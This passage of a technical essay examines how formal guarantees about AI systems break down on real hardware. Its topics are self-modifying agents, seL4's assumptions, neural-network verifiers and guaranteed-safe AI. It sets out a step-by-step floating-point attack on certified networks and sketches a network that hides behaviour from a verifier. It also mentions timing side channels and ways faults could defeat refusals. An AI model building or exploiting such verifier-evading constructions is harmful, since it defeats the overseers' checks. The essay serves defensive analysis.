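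For transient faults, an engineer may be able to justify the stronger claim that for *every* invalid proof, whoever chose it, the probability that a fault makes the checker accept it is at most ε. The proposer cannot foresee when a cosmic ray will strike, so the probability of any false acceptance in n submissions is then at most nε. With 10¹² submissions and an ε of 10⁻⁹, this bound is useless because nε is 1,000. If the checker must accept the same proof in two independent runs, the bound falls to 10⁻¹⁸ for each proof and 10⁻⁶ for the whole search.

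No such statement can be made about a permanent defect, because there is some invalid proof that the defective checker accepts every time. In this case, the second run needs a checker of a different design. Limiting how many proofs the proposer may submit would also help, provided the proposer cannot work out in advance where the defect is.

More recent work on tiling requires a similar condition. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes a theorem that assumes an agent knows which choice will be best for its future self. If this knowledge is off by at most ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε. The error bound must hold uniformly, because what the agent later observes depends on how it modifies itself, and an error that is small on average could be large for the one modification the agent selects.

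This ε measures what the agent doesn't know, so it does not cover an agent that correctly identifies the best action but performs a different one because of a fault. Other work in this line concerns problems that would exist even on a perfect computer. For example, *Vingean Reflection* (2015) is about how an agent can reason reliably about successors whose actions it cannot predict. Applying any of these results to a real machine still requires adding a fault model.

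### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a self-modifying machine with explicit hardware assumptions. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

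Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every such switch is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding those later rewrites, so a theorem that switching now is better already accounts for them. He uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that later rewrites might be destructive. The machine makes its first change only if the change is useful, by its present utility function, for everything that follows.

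Some of the axioms describe the hardware. One example concerns the instruction pointer, which holds the memory address of the processor's next instruction. If the pointer holds n and no jump or overflow is due, it holds n + 1 in the next cycle. Other axioms cover the initial contents of memory, the environment and the way rewards arrive. Nearly every proof about the machine's future uses the hardware axioms, so if a chip skips a single instruction, nearly all of those proofs have a false premise.

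The Gödel machine also separates the search for proofs from their verification. The programs that search for proofs can use any method, but they can alter the current proof only through six instructions, none of which can add an incorrect theorem. The machine can start a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, only through one of these instructions, which first checks that the last line of the proof has the required form.

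That is true of the abstract machine. In a physical machine, a fault could change the instruction pointer to the address of the candidate the searcher is testing. The machine has proved nothing about that candidate.

Another of the six instructions reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a theorem. Schmidhuber justifies this by saying that the computation so far has already shown the theorem to be true. He excludes values that might change while the machine is reading them, but a bit flip causes a different problem. Suppose a memory cell started at 0 and no instruction has written to it, so the axioms imply that it holds 0. If a bit flip changes it to 1 and the machine then reads the cell, it adds the theorem that the cell holds 1 and can prove both statements.

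In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the current candidate is an improvement, however bad it is. The verification instructions would accept the proof even while working perfectly. So a flip in a cell unrelated to the agent's goals could lead the machine to accept any rewrite. The searcher might well find such a proof, because it is biased toward short proof-generating programs, and a proof from a contradiction can be much shorter than a proof of a real improvement. Schmidhuber's theorem does not exclude this, since it assumes consistent axioms, and the axioms become inconsistent once the machine adds what it has read.

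In a short passage on probabilistic hardware, Schmidhuber writes that any physical hardware is error-prone and that a realistic Gödel machine should take this into account. It would treat its own hardware as probabilistic, as it already treats its environment. No theorem would then be certain, and at best a statement would be true "with such and such probability". He adds that this avoids some consistency problems, because an unexpected observation does not contradict a prediction with a probability below 1. In the case of the flipped cell, if the axioms imply only that the cell *very probably* holds 0, then reading a 1 is surprising but does not let the machine prove anything absurd.

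A further advantage, which he doesn't mention, is that the machine compares expected utilities over its whole remaining life. If its axioms describe hardware faults accurately, the comparison includes faults during future checks, so a rewrite that introduced a less reliable checker would have lower expected utility. The calculation would also include the accumulation of errors over a billion modifications, which is better than attaching "with probability 1 − ε" to each step separately.

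However, Schmidhuber gives the extension only two paragraphs and calls it straightforward, which it isn't. He does not restate or prove his theorem for error-prone hardware. The original proof assumes that the machine switches only when it has a valid proof that switching is better, but a machine with an unreliable checker may switch without one.

The extended machine would also need axioms for the probability of each kind of fault. The simplest axioms would treat faults as independent of the program, which is wrong for row-hammer and for defects that only certain inputs trigger. The searcher examines a huge number of candidate rewrites and picks one with high calculated utility, so if the axioms set the probability of some fault too low, it will tend to favour rewrites whose utility is overestimated as a result. This is the same kind of selection as in the coin example, but it could happen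 without anyone knowing about the error, whereas the proposer there knew how the coin had landed.

The machine calculates "such and such probability" on the hardware whose reliability is in question, so the result, like the one-in-a-billion report, is conditional on that hardware working correctly. A second calculation can check the first, but that runs on hardware too. Eventually, people outside the machine have to make the estimate by measuring how often checkers of this kind accept invalid proofs and establishing whether the proposer can affect when this happens.

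## Checking formally verified software and guaranteed-safe AI

Nobody has built a Gödel machine, but formally verified software already runs on real computers. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers publish a list of the assumptions behind their proofs. Readers can use such a list to separate the assumptions that further proofs could remove from those that no proof can remove. The same distinction is useful for two newer kinds of guarantee, one for neural networks and one for whole AI systems.

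### What the seL4 developers proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is one designed to be as small as possible. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe the seL4 microkernel, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor its instructions directly. They proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Given their assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

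The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, the executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. To connect a concrete description to a more abstract one, the team defined a relation R between their states. They showed that if R holds between a concrete state s and an abstract state σ, and the concrete machine can step from s to s′, then the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. By induction, every run of the C code matches a run of the abstract specification.

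This is nearly the condition that a device must satisfy to realise a model, except that both sides here are mathematical objects, so a proof can establish it. Later work added an automatic tool that checks that the machine code matches the C code. On the processor types that this tool supports, the checks cover every step from the specification to the machine instructions, leaving only the step from the instructions to the chip unchecked.

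The 2009 proof, which stops at the C code, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. It was worth doing because verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects. Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had found another 16 before that verification began in earnest.

The proof also covers some hardware faults. Klein and colleagues model a user program as something that may change any memory it has access to in any way, so that the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs. The model therefore already allows for a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a program's own memory while that program is running. The program may misbehave, but the kernel will still keep it out of other programs' memory. The proof doesn't cover a flip in the kernel's page tables, which record where each program's memory is. One wrong bit there could give a program access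 to the kernel's memory.

The team treated parts of the hardware the same way. Where they could, they allowed a device to give any response, so that the proof would rest on fewer assumptions about the hardware. This works only for parts whose behaviour the theorem doesn't depend on. It wouldn't work for the processor, because little could be proved about a kernel if an "add" instruction might do anything.

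### The published assumptions

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list, which is longer in some places and shorter in one.

| What the proofs take on trust | Status today |
|---|---|
| C compiler and linker | No longer needed where the binary check is available and the build uses the right settings |
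| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) | Still assumed |
| Management of caches and address translation | Still assumed |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code | Still assumed, though the developers verified a design for an earlier version |
| Devices that access memory directly | Must be absent or well behaved |
| No information channels outside the model (confidentiality proof only) | Known to be false, since timing channels exist |
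| Hardware that works as the formal model predicts | Still assumed |

The compiler is the clearest success. The tool checks the compiler's machine code against the C code, so bugs in the compiler don't matter as long as this particular output is right. The check should also catch a hardware fault during compilation, because a flipped bit that changed the program's behaviour would make the two disagree. It can't catch a bit that flips later, when someone copies the finished kernel to another machine.

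Removing the compiler from the trusted base seems worthwhile, even though it meant adding other tools. The binary check relies on several automated tools, and the seL4 developers concede that two of them don't provide the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant they use for the rest.

Address translation shows why the low-level assumptions matter. A processor keeps recent page-table entries in a small store called the TLB. When the kernel takes memory away from a program, it must also make the processor discard the old entry, or the program may keep its access. The C-level proof does not model this, and in 2009 Klein and colleagues relied on ordinary testing for it. A related gap concerns the kernel's own memory accesses, which also pass through translation. The developers proved a set of conditions under which this is harmless, but readers have to trust them that the set is complete.

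Devices with direct memory access are probably the biggest practical worry for a computer that runs AI, because they write to memory without going through the processor and so could overwrite the kernel. According to the seL4 developers, the proofs hold on a machine with such devices only if someone formally verifies their drivers. Graphics processors and network cards normally transfer data this way, and an AI server contains many of them. A developer who says that an AI system runs on a verified kernel should therefore be able to explain what stops those devices from writing to the wrong place.

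The side-channel assumption is unusual because the developers know it is false. It affects only the proof that secrets don't leak, which remains valid for the channels included in the formal model. However, that proof does not help prevent an AI system from passing messages by varying how long its computations take.

The developers think that further proof could in theory remove all the assumptions about software, and they mention other research groups that have verified assembly code and hardware management. They make no such claim about the physical machine. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory, they write, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". They also tell anyone who doubts the proof to worry instead about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker.

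### Moving the boundary towards the chip

Engineers can extend the chain of proofs below the instruction set by proving that a processor's circuit carries out each instruction as the manual describes. Avra Cohn's work on the Viper processor was an early attempt. Refinement is transitive, so if the circuit refines the instruction set, the machine code refines the C code, and the C code refines the specification, then the whole system refines the specification. Someone relying on such a chain would no longer have to trust the processor's manual, but would have to trust that the chip behaves like the circuit in the model.

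This removes logic bugs, the design mistakes that every chip of a type shares. It doesn't prevent manufacturing defects or particle strikes, because the modeled circuit has neither. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ of executing its program unfaithfully, and that design mistakes account for a tenth of this. A perfect proof of the circuit would reduce the probability only to 9 × 10⁻⁵.

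A proof that the processor's design is correct might help much more if the processor runs a system that searches for ways to get a result, because the search can find a design mistake and then rely on it. The share of a risk that design mistakes cause in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how much the proof would help against an adversary.

The chain can never reach the physical chip, because Cohn and Fetzer's point about proofs and devices applies at every level. If someone derives the behaviour of a processor's gates from a model of transistors, the theorem is still about a description of transistors. There will always be a lowest description, and the claim that a particular piece of silicon fits it has to rest on something other than proof. The seL4 developers acknowledge that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

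Fetzer's argument is correct, but less follows from it than he thought. Some boundary between what is proved and what must be checked by observation will always remain, but verification can move it to a place where evidence is easier to get. A kernel can receive far too many sequences of requests to test them all. Measuring how often a certain kind of memory loses a bit is much easier. Evidence about a chip can also be reused. If a million machines have used the same processor for a year, their record is relevant to every program that will run on it, including new ones.

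This reuse is limited when faults depend on the input, as they did in core 59. Evidence from other people's workloads supports claims about accidental faults in similar workloads more strongly than claims about an AI system that chooses its own inputs.

### Proofs over the real numbers

Neural-network verifiers raise a different problem, because the proof can fail to apply to the chip even when the chip is perfect. A typical verifier tries to prove that a network is robust around some input. For example, if the network classifies a picture as a cat, the verifier tries to show that no small change to the pixels would change the classification. Let g(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The property to prove is that g(x) > 0 for every picture x within a distance r of the original.

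The trouble is that g usually stands for a function of real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes in floating point and rounds as it goes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit the difference. They trained robust classifiers on two standard sets of small images and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed either to prove robustness or to produce a counterexample. Their attack has three steps:

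1. Take an image that the network classifies robustly, according to the verifier, and dim it until it is barely robust. Dimming it further by less than one part in ten million would make the verifier withdraw its claim.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a mistake.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels, for up to 1,000 rounds, until rounding errors tip the network into a different answer.

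They tried five implementations of the same mathematical operation, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Each rounds differently, so each needed its own images. They found successful images for all five, and in every case the verifier had reported that no such image existed.

This gives little reason to worry about accidents, because the attack needs an image almost exactly on the edge of what the verifier will certify, and few images lie there by chance. The attack matters more if someone is looking for such images, or if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard point out that a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from somebody it doesn't trust.

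Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied this second case and got a much worse result. They built networks that detect how the machine computes and change their behaviour accordingly, without needing a special input. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Here is a simplified illustration of how this can work, which is not their own construction. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, a computer cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Let

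d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

In real arithmetic d is 1, but in single precision it is 0. Now let the network's output be

y = s(x) + max(0, h(x) − K·d),

where s is the behaviour that the verifier is meant to see, h is a hidden behaviour that is never negative, and K is larger than any value of h. With d = 1, the second term is always zero and the network computes s. With d = 0, it computes s + h. A proof over the real numbers would correctly establish that the hidden term has no effect, and on the deployed machine the term would have its full effect every time.

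Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because they would only confirm that d is 1. Interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use to handle rounding, isn't enough either. It carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation and rounds them outwards, so that the exact result always lies between them. If the verifier computes d in a different order, as (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, nothing needs rounding and both limits are exactly 1. These limits are correct for the real number d, but a machine that adds in the original order gets 0.

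Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its claims are true of the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they are true of the deployed network. They know of no method that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary from run to run, as it does when many circuits add up parts of a sum in parallel. The difficulty is the number of possible orders. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a layer of a neural network may add thousands.

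A developer can avoid some of this by fixing the order and verifying the network in that order. Another way is to use integers or fixed-point numbers, for which rounding is easier to control. Both papers mention versions of this second option. A third is to prove a bound on the rounding error and require a margin larger than the bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is concerned with certificates that use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes g by at most L·r. If the deployed computation never differs from the exact one by more than e, and it gives a margin of M at the original picture, then at distance r it gives at least

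M − 2e − L·r.

The network is robust out to a distance of (M − 2e)/L, where one e allows for error in the measured margin and the other for error at the new picture. If M is 0.5 and L is 10, a rounding error e of 0.01 reduces this distance by only 4%, from 0.05 to 0.048.

The bound e has to be derived from the network's own weights and cover every order in which the machine might add. For the network with the hidden term, a valid e would be at least as large as h, so the network would correctly lose its certificate. A developer who instead picks a small allowance for rounding gets no protection from a hostile network.

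None of this covers hardware faults, because even a floating-point proof, which models the chip more accurately, assumes that the chip always works. An allowance of 0.01 may be generous for rounding error, but one flipped exponent bit can change a number by far more.

### Whether guaranteed-safe AI includes the computer

A robustness proof is about a network's answers, whereas most people care about what happens when somebody acts on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about the consequences. Their formal definition has four parts:

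- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action for every possible history of observations and actions;
- a world model m, which takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next;
- a safety specification ψ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt;
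- a verifier V, an algorithm that computes or estimates this number.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a permissible range.

None of the four represents the computer that evaluates the policy, which the definition treats as a function. Suppose the policy selects "brake" and a fault turns this into "accelerate". The world model can predict what happens after either action, but the definition doesn't allow for the car performing a different action from the one the policy selected.

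A careful modeller could add this, because the world model returns a set of distributions and so can represent uncertainty. The set for "brake" could include the outcomes of any action that a fault might produce instead. But a fault can also corrupt the policy's input or its weights. The input is the whole history, which the machine has to keep in memory, so a flipped bit may make the machine respond to a history that never happened. If the flip is in the weights, the machine computes some other policy π′, and the verifier's result for π does not apply to π′. To cover these cases, the state of the world has to include the contents of the computer's memory.

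Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee should apply to an AI agent together with other physical, hardware and software components, and they require the world model to cover every effect of the system that is relevant to safety. Read strictly, this includes the effects of a failing chip, but their examples suggest that they did not have chip failures in mind. Of the eight problems they work through, only managing a data centre explicitly lists computing hardware in the world model, and there the hardware is what the AI manages. The world model for a self-driving car covers the car's other components, the people and objects around it, the weather and the time of day.

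They do have a way of putting numbers on a world model that may be wrong. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula covers hardware faults if ε includes them, and the risk then accumulates over steps as it did over self-modifications. Errors don't have to be independent, as long as ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step regardless of what happened before, including what the AI did.

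Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps each proof manageable, but a thousand periods of a million steps have as many chances for a fault as one period of a billion. Verifying again helps against faults mainly if the operator also reloads the program and its weights from a clean copy, so that a flipped bit cannot carry over into the next period.

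The verifier also runs on a computer that the world model leaves out. This is a smaller problem if the verifier produces a proof, because processors of different designs can each check it, as with the self-modifying agent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, and the checking can take a week if necessary. The computer that drives the car has to be right within milliseconds, and the car acts on its answer alone. Some verifiers that Dalrymple and colleagues would accept produce an estimate instead of a proof, and checking an estimate means repeating the whole calculation.

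### The critics and the reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model with a few billion weights is far too large for present verification tools. He adds that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers leads to "completely irrelevant" conclusions. He also argues that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality.

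A real-number proof is relevant to the deployed network if it has a large enough margin and a proper bound on rounding, so "completely irrelevant" is too strong. The results of Szász and colleagues do support him when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier, possibly including a misaligned AI system that helped design it. His complaint about world models is one that Cohn could have made about chips. The answer to both is that moving the problem is useful if it ends up somewhere that people can gather evidence.

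*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic, Andrew Dickson, whose objection concerns hardware more directly. He notes that verifying the Perseverance Mars lander's software did not rule out failure from a short circuit or a defective transistor. He also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects.

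That article's main reply is that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature without predicting the temperature itself. The article calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for much that can't. A proof that holds for everything the model allows therefore also holds in the real world. The article adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

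This reply works well for temperatures but less well for computers. A fully cautious model of memory would allow any bits to flip at any time, and no program is safe under that model, because enough flips can turn it into any other program. A model that allows no flips gives useful theorems, but it is false. To get a theorem that is both useful and true, someone has to decide which faults to allow, design the system to tolerate them, and estimate the probability of the rest. Sound overapproximation therefore can't replace a quantitative fault model.

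A second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. A monitor can detect the results of a hardware fault that nobody predicted, but only after the wrong command has had some effect, and only if the fault hasn't also disabled the monitor.

The article describes a design that partly deals with the delay. An advanced controller may take any action that keeps the system in a condition from which the backup controller can recover, so verification has to look only a couple of steps ahead. Hardware faults require a stricter condition, because a fault may make the machine send a command the controller didn't choose. Every command the machine could physically send should leave the system recoverable, at least for one step. A drone at high altitude might satisfy this, but a surgical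 robot in the middle of a cut probably would not.

The article answers Dickson's question about whether this is the right machine by saying that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed it since. It concedes that people also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Authentication helps against someone who swaps the software, but a chip with a defect like the one in core 59 could hold the right keys, run the right software, pass every cryptographic check and still compute 1.1⁵³ incorrectly. Dickson's worry about manufacturing defects therefore remains, and addressing it requires testing.

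### Provably compliant hardware

Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want the proof to cover the hardware too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for "provably compliant systems". It begins with simple components such as sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. Designers then combine these into larger systems, whose proofs rely on the proofs of their parts. The proposal is motivated by attacks that have already defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

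This could work well for certain faults, such as row-hammer. A physical model of the memory chip might identify every access pattern that causes the fault. A compiler could then avoid those patterns, or a designer could change the chip.

Physics cannot supply the whole proof, though. Dalrymple and colleagues think that our best theories are completely accurate within certain domains, but they acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions, which people have to learn from observation. Their example is whether a molecule is toxic to human cells. Similarly, the laws of physics and a chip's design determine how a chip made exactly to that design would behave. Whether the factory made a particular chip that way depends on where its atoms are, so Fetzer's boundary applies even at the atomic level.

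Particle strikes are also a problem for a proof that a component always meets its specification. No shielding or design makes them impossible, so the theorem would have to state a probability. Small probabilities add up across components. If a system has a million components, and each has a probability of at most 10⁻¹² per year of failing undetected, the probability that at least one does so is at most 10⁻⁶ per year. This limit holds even if one cause can make many components fail together, provided that each component's figure already accounts for such causes.

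The most ambitious part of the proposal is that each component should follow a protocol "guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering". If this were possible, silent data corruption would become a visible failure, and the fail-stop assumption would be proven. The designers intend a component that detects tampering to erase its secret keys. This protects the keys but stops the component from doing anything that requires them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup will need its own computer, preferably with a separate power supply and a different type of processor, so that the same problem is less likely to stop both.

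## Checking conclusions drawn from a model's stored weights

Current verification tools cannot handle a large language model, so people who want to know whether one is safe usually test its answers or examine its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. To examine the activations, they load the file of weights and feed in text. They might conclude that the model represents some concept, such as whether a request is harmful, or that it will never help with a certain crime.

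The analyst draws conclusions from a file of weights on one computer. Users talk to a service that runs on other computers, often from a different version of the file. The conclusions apply to the service only if nothing important changes between the file and the service's output.

| Link | What can change | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Someone edits it, or a disk error corrupts it | Its hash (a short number computed from the whole file) no longer matches |
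| Copy in memory | A bit flips during or after loading | Often not at all, though every later answer uses the wrong weight until someone reloads the file |
| Reduced-precision version | Rounding changes most of the weights | Slightly different answers |
| Compiled program | The compiler regroups or mistranslates an operation | Wrong results, perhaps only on some chips |
| Arithmetic on the chip | A fault corrupts a result, or the chip adds numbers in another order | A crash, a changed word or nothing |
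| Output | The software picks the wrong word, or sends the request to the wrong server | Odd or worse text, which looks like an ordinary mistake |

Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only the output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could change the computation without a customer noticing, including using a smaller model, lowering the precision of the weights, skipping layers and returning a stored answer to a similar question. All of these save money, so a provider might make them deliberately, unlike errors caused by cosmic rays, which are accidental.

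### The file that people actually run

Developers often save memory by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. In a common method, a small block of weights shares one scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.147 is stored as 7 and used as 0.14.

Developers increasingly sign a model's full-precision weights so that users can check where they came from. But many people run a quantised file made by someone else, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler and processor settings used for quantisation, so nobody could rebuild the files from the published record alone. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version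 of Linux.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files for each of four models whose publisher disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published description alone. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly. One detail was which parts of the model had been stored at higher precision. The other was whether the compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny rounding difference can change the scale the software picks for a block, and therefore the weights it stores.

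In their test, fusing the two operations made no measurable difference to how well the model predicted text. Differences between copies still matter, because variation among untampered copies can mask tampering. Random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or about 3 million in the 1.5-billion-weight model they tested, could go undetected. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words.

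Exact rebuilding would catch both kinds of tampering, but it would not catch full-precision weights designed to produce a harmful model when quantised without tampering. Correct conclusions about the full-precision file could then fail to hold for the model people use. The simplest remedy is to study the quantised file as well.

Quantisation usually changes text less than one might expect. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that a slightly misconfigured model often chose the same token (a word or piece of a word) as a correctly configured one over 95% of the time. However, they also cite tests in which some companies served versions of the Kimi K2 model that scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version in how they called external tools.

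### Intact weights and wrong answers

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), "infrastructure bugs alone" caused the company's Claude models to give worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. A second, a misconfiguration, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

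The third involved a compiler. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, the sampler, picks one. Anthropic's chips were supposed to compute these probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to a 32-bit format. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then gave different results, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the candidates.

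Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast routine for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

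Suppose a model is asked a dangerous question and gives a 97% probability to the token that begins a refusal. If the sampler mistakenly drops that token, it has to choose from the remaining 3%, which might all begin a helpful answer. The weights and activations would be unchanged, because the error happens after the model has finished computing. This example is invented, and Anthropic's account concerns the quality of answers, not refusals.

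None of the three bugs was strictly a hardware fault, but the service still failed to execute the intended program faithfully. Anthropic's tests, which included safety evaluations, did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This recovery makes it hard to detect errors in the underlying computation from the model's output.

### Rounding differences between machines

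The output can also change without any fault. Rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers, and that order varies with the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, always picked the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running four models in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of chips and in how many questions they processed at once. The models always picked the likeliest token. One model that reasons at length before answering showed the largest effect on a mathematics test called AIME'24:

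| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 percentage points | about 9,190 tokens |
| float16 | 5.74 percentage points | about 5,990 tokens |
| 32-bit | 0 | 0 |

Such large differences begin with near-ties between possible next words. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but in another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers then continued from different words. The two models that didn't reason at length varied much less, by under two percentage points on the same test, probably because shorter answers have fewer near-ties.

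Rounding differences between machines mostly affect choices that were already close. A model that refuses a request by a wide margin will probably refuse it on every machine, but one that barely refuses may comply on some. An evaluation that reports only "refused" hides this difference, so evaluators should also report the margin. They could also do the arithmetic in 32 bits. Yuan and colleagues describe a way to do this while still storing the weights in 16 bits, but the results apply to the deployed service only if it does its arithmetic the same way.

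### One flipped bit

A hardware fault can change a number by far more than rounding does, depending on which bit it hits. The bits of 0.5 in bfloat16 show why some flips hardly matter and others are disastrous:

0 01111110 0000000

The eight exponent bits in the middle encode 126, and the format subtracts 127 to get an exponent of −1. Flipping the last fraction bit multiplies the value by only 1 + 1/128, giving 0.50390625. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the 126 to 254, so the value jumps from 2⁻¹ to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

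That highest exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, so flipping it almost always makes a weight enormous. The float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is bad but much less extreme. In an 8-bit integer, a single flip changes the value by at most half the format's range.

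### What fault-injection studies found

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested how such errors affect a whole model. They flipped one bit per trial in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights and used 13 tests, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5.01 on tests where the model writes out its answer. Most flips did no harm because later layers dampened the error.

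The highest exponent bit was the exception. On one test, flipping it lowered a model's score from 84% to about 63%, while flipping any other bit left the score above 80%. Of the formats compared, quantised whole numbers recovered best, followed by float16, 32-bit numbers and bfloat16. This order fits the arithmetic above. A 32-bit number has the same exponent range as bfloat16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit because it has twice as many bits.

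Faults in stored weights also tended to do more damage in long answers than faults in a single calculation, because a wrong weight affects every later token, while a calculation error can disappear if it doesn't change the current token. In multiple-choice tests, the first token usually settles the answer, so a calculation error there was much worse than a later one. Something similar may be true of refusals if the first few words determine whether the model refuses or complies, but these experiments did not test that.

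Huang and colleagues injected faults into weights and activations, which leaves out faults that make a program read the wrong address or crash. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits in the values that individual chip instructions use. They tested six smaller models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. One fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average and eight faults disturbed 85.6%. If the faults acted independently, eight would disturb about 86% of runs (1 − 0.783⁸), so they seem to have been almost independent.

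Most disturbed runs crashed. Chai and colleagues counted a run as silently corrupted if even one token differed from the fault-free output. This happened in under 1% of runs when the flip was in the lower bits, and in as many as 24% when it was in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number. One flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread to the output.

These percentages don't show how often faults occur, and neither study measured refusals or any other safety behaviour. The percentages also depend on the fault model. *ReaLM* (2025), for example, assumes that error-correcting codes handle memory faults and that permanent errors are relatively easy to detect, so it studies only brief calculation errors. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but a favourable result would not be evidence that a model can tolerate a permanent, silent defect like the one in core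 59.

### "Represents X" and "never does Y"

How much hardware faults matter depends on what the analyst concluded. Suppose the analyst claims that a model represents whether a request is harmful, because a simple classifier reading the model's activations can tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 95% accuracy on 10,000 examples. If one run in a million suffers a fault, the chance that any of those examples was affected is about 1%, and a single wrong result would hardly change the score. Because the claim describes a general pattern, scattered random faults would not overturn it.

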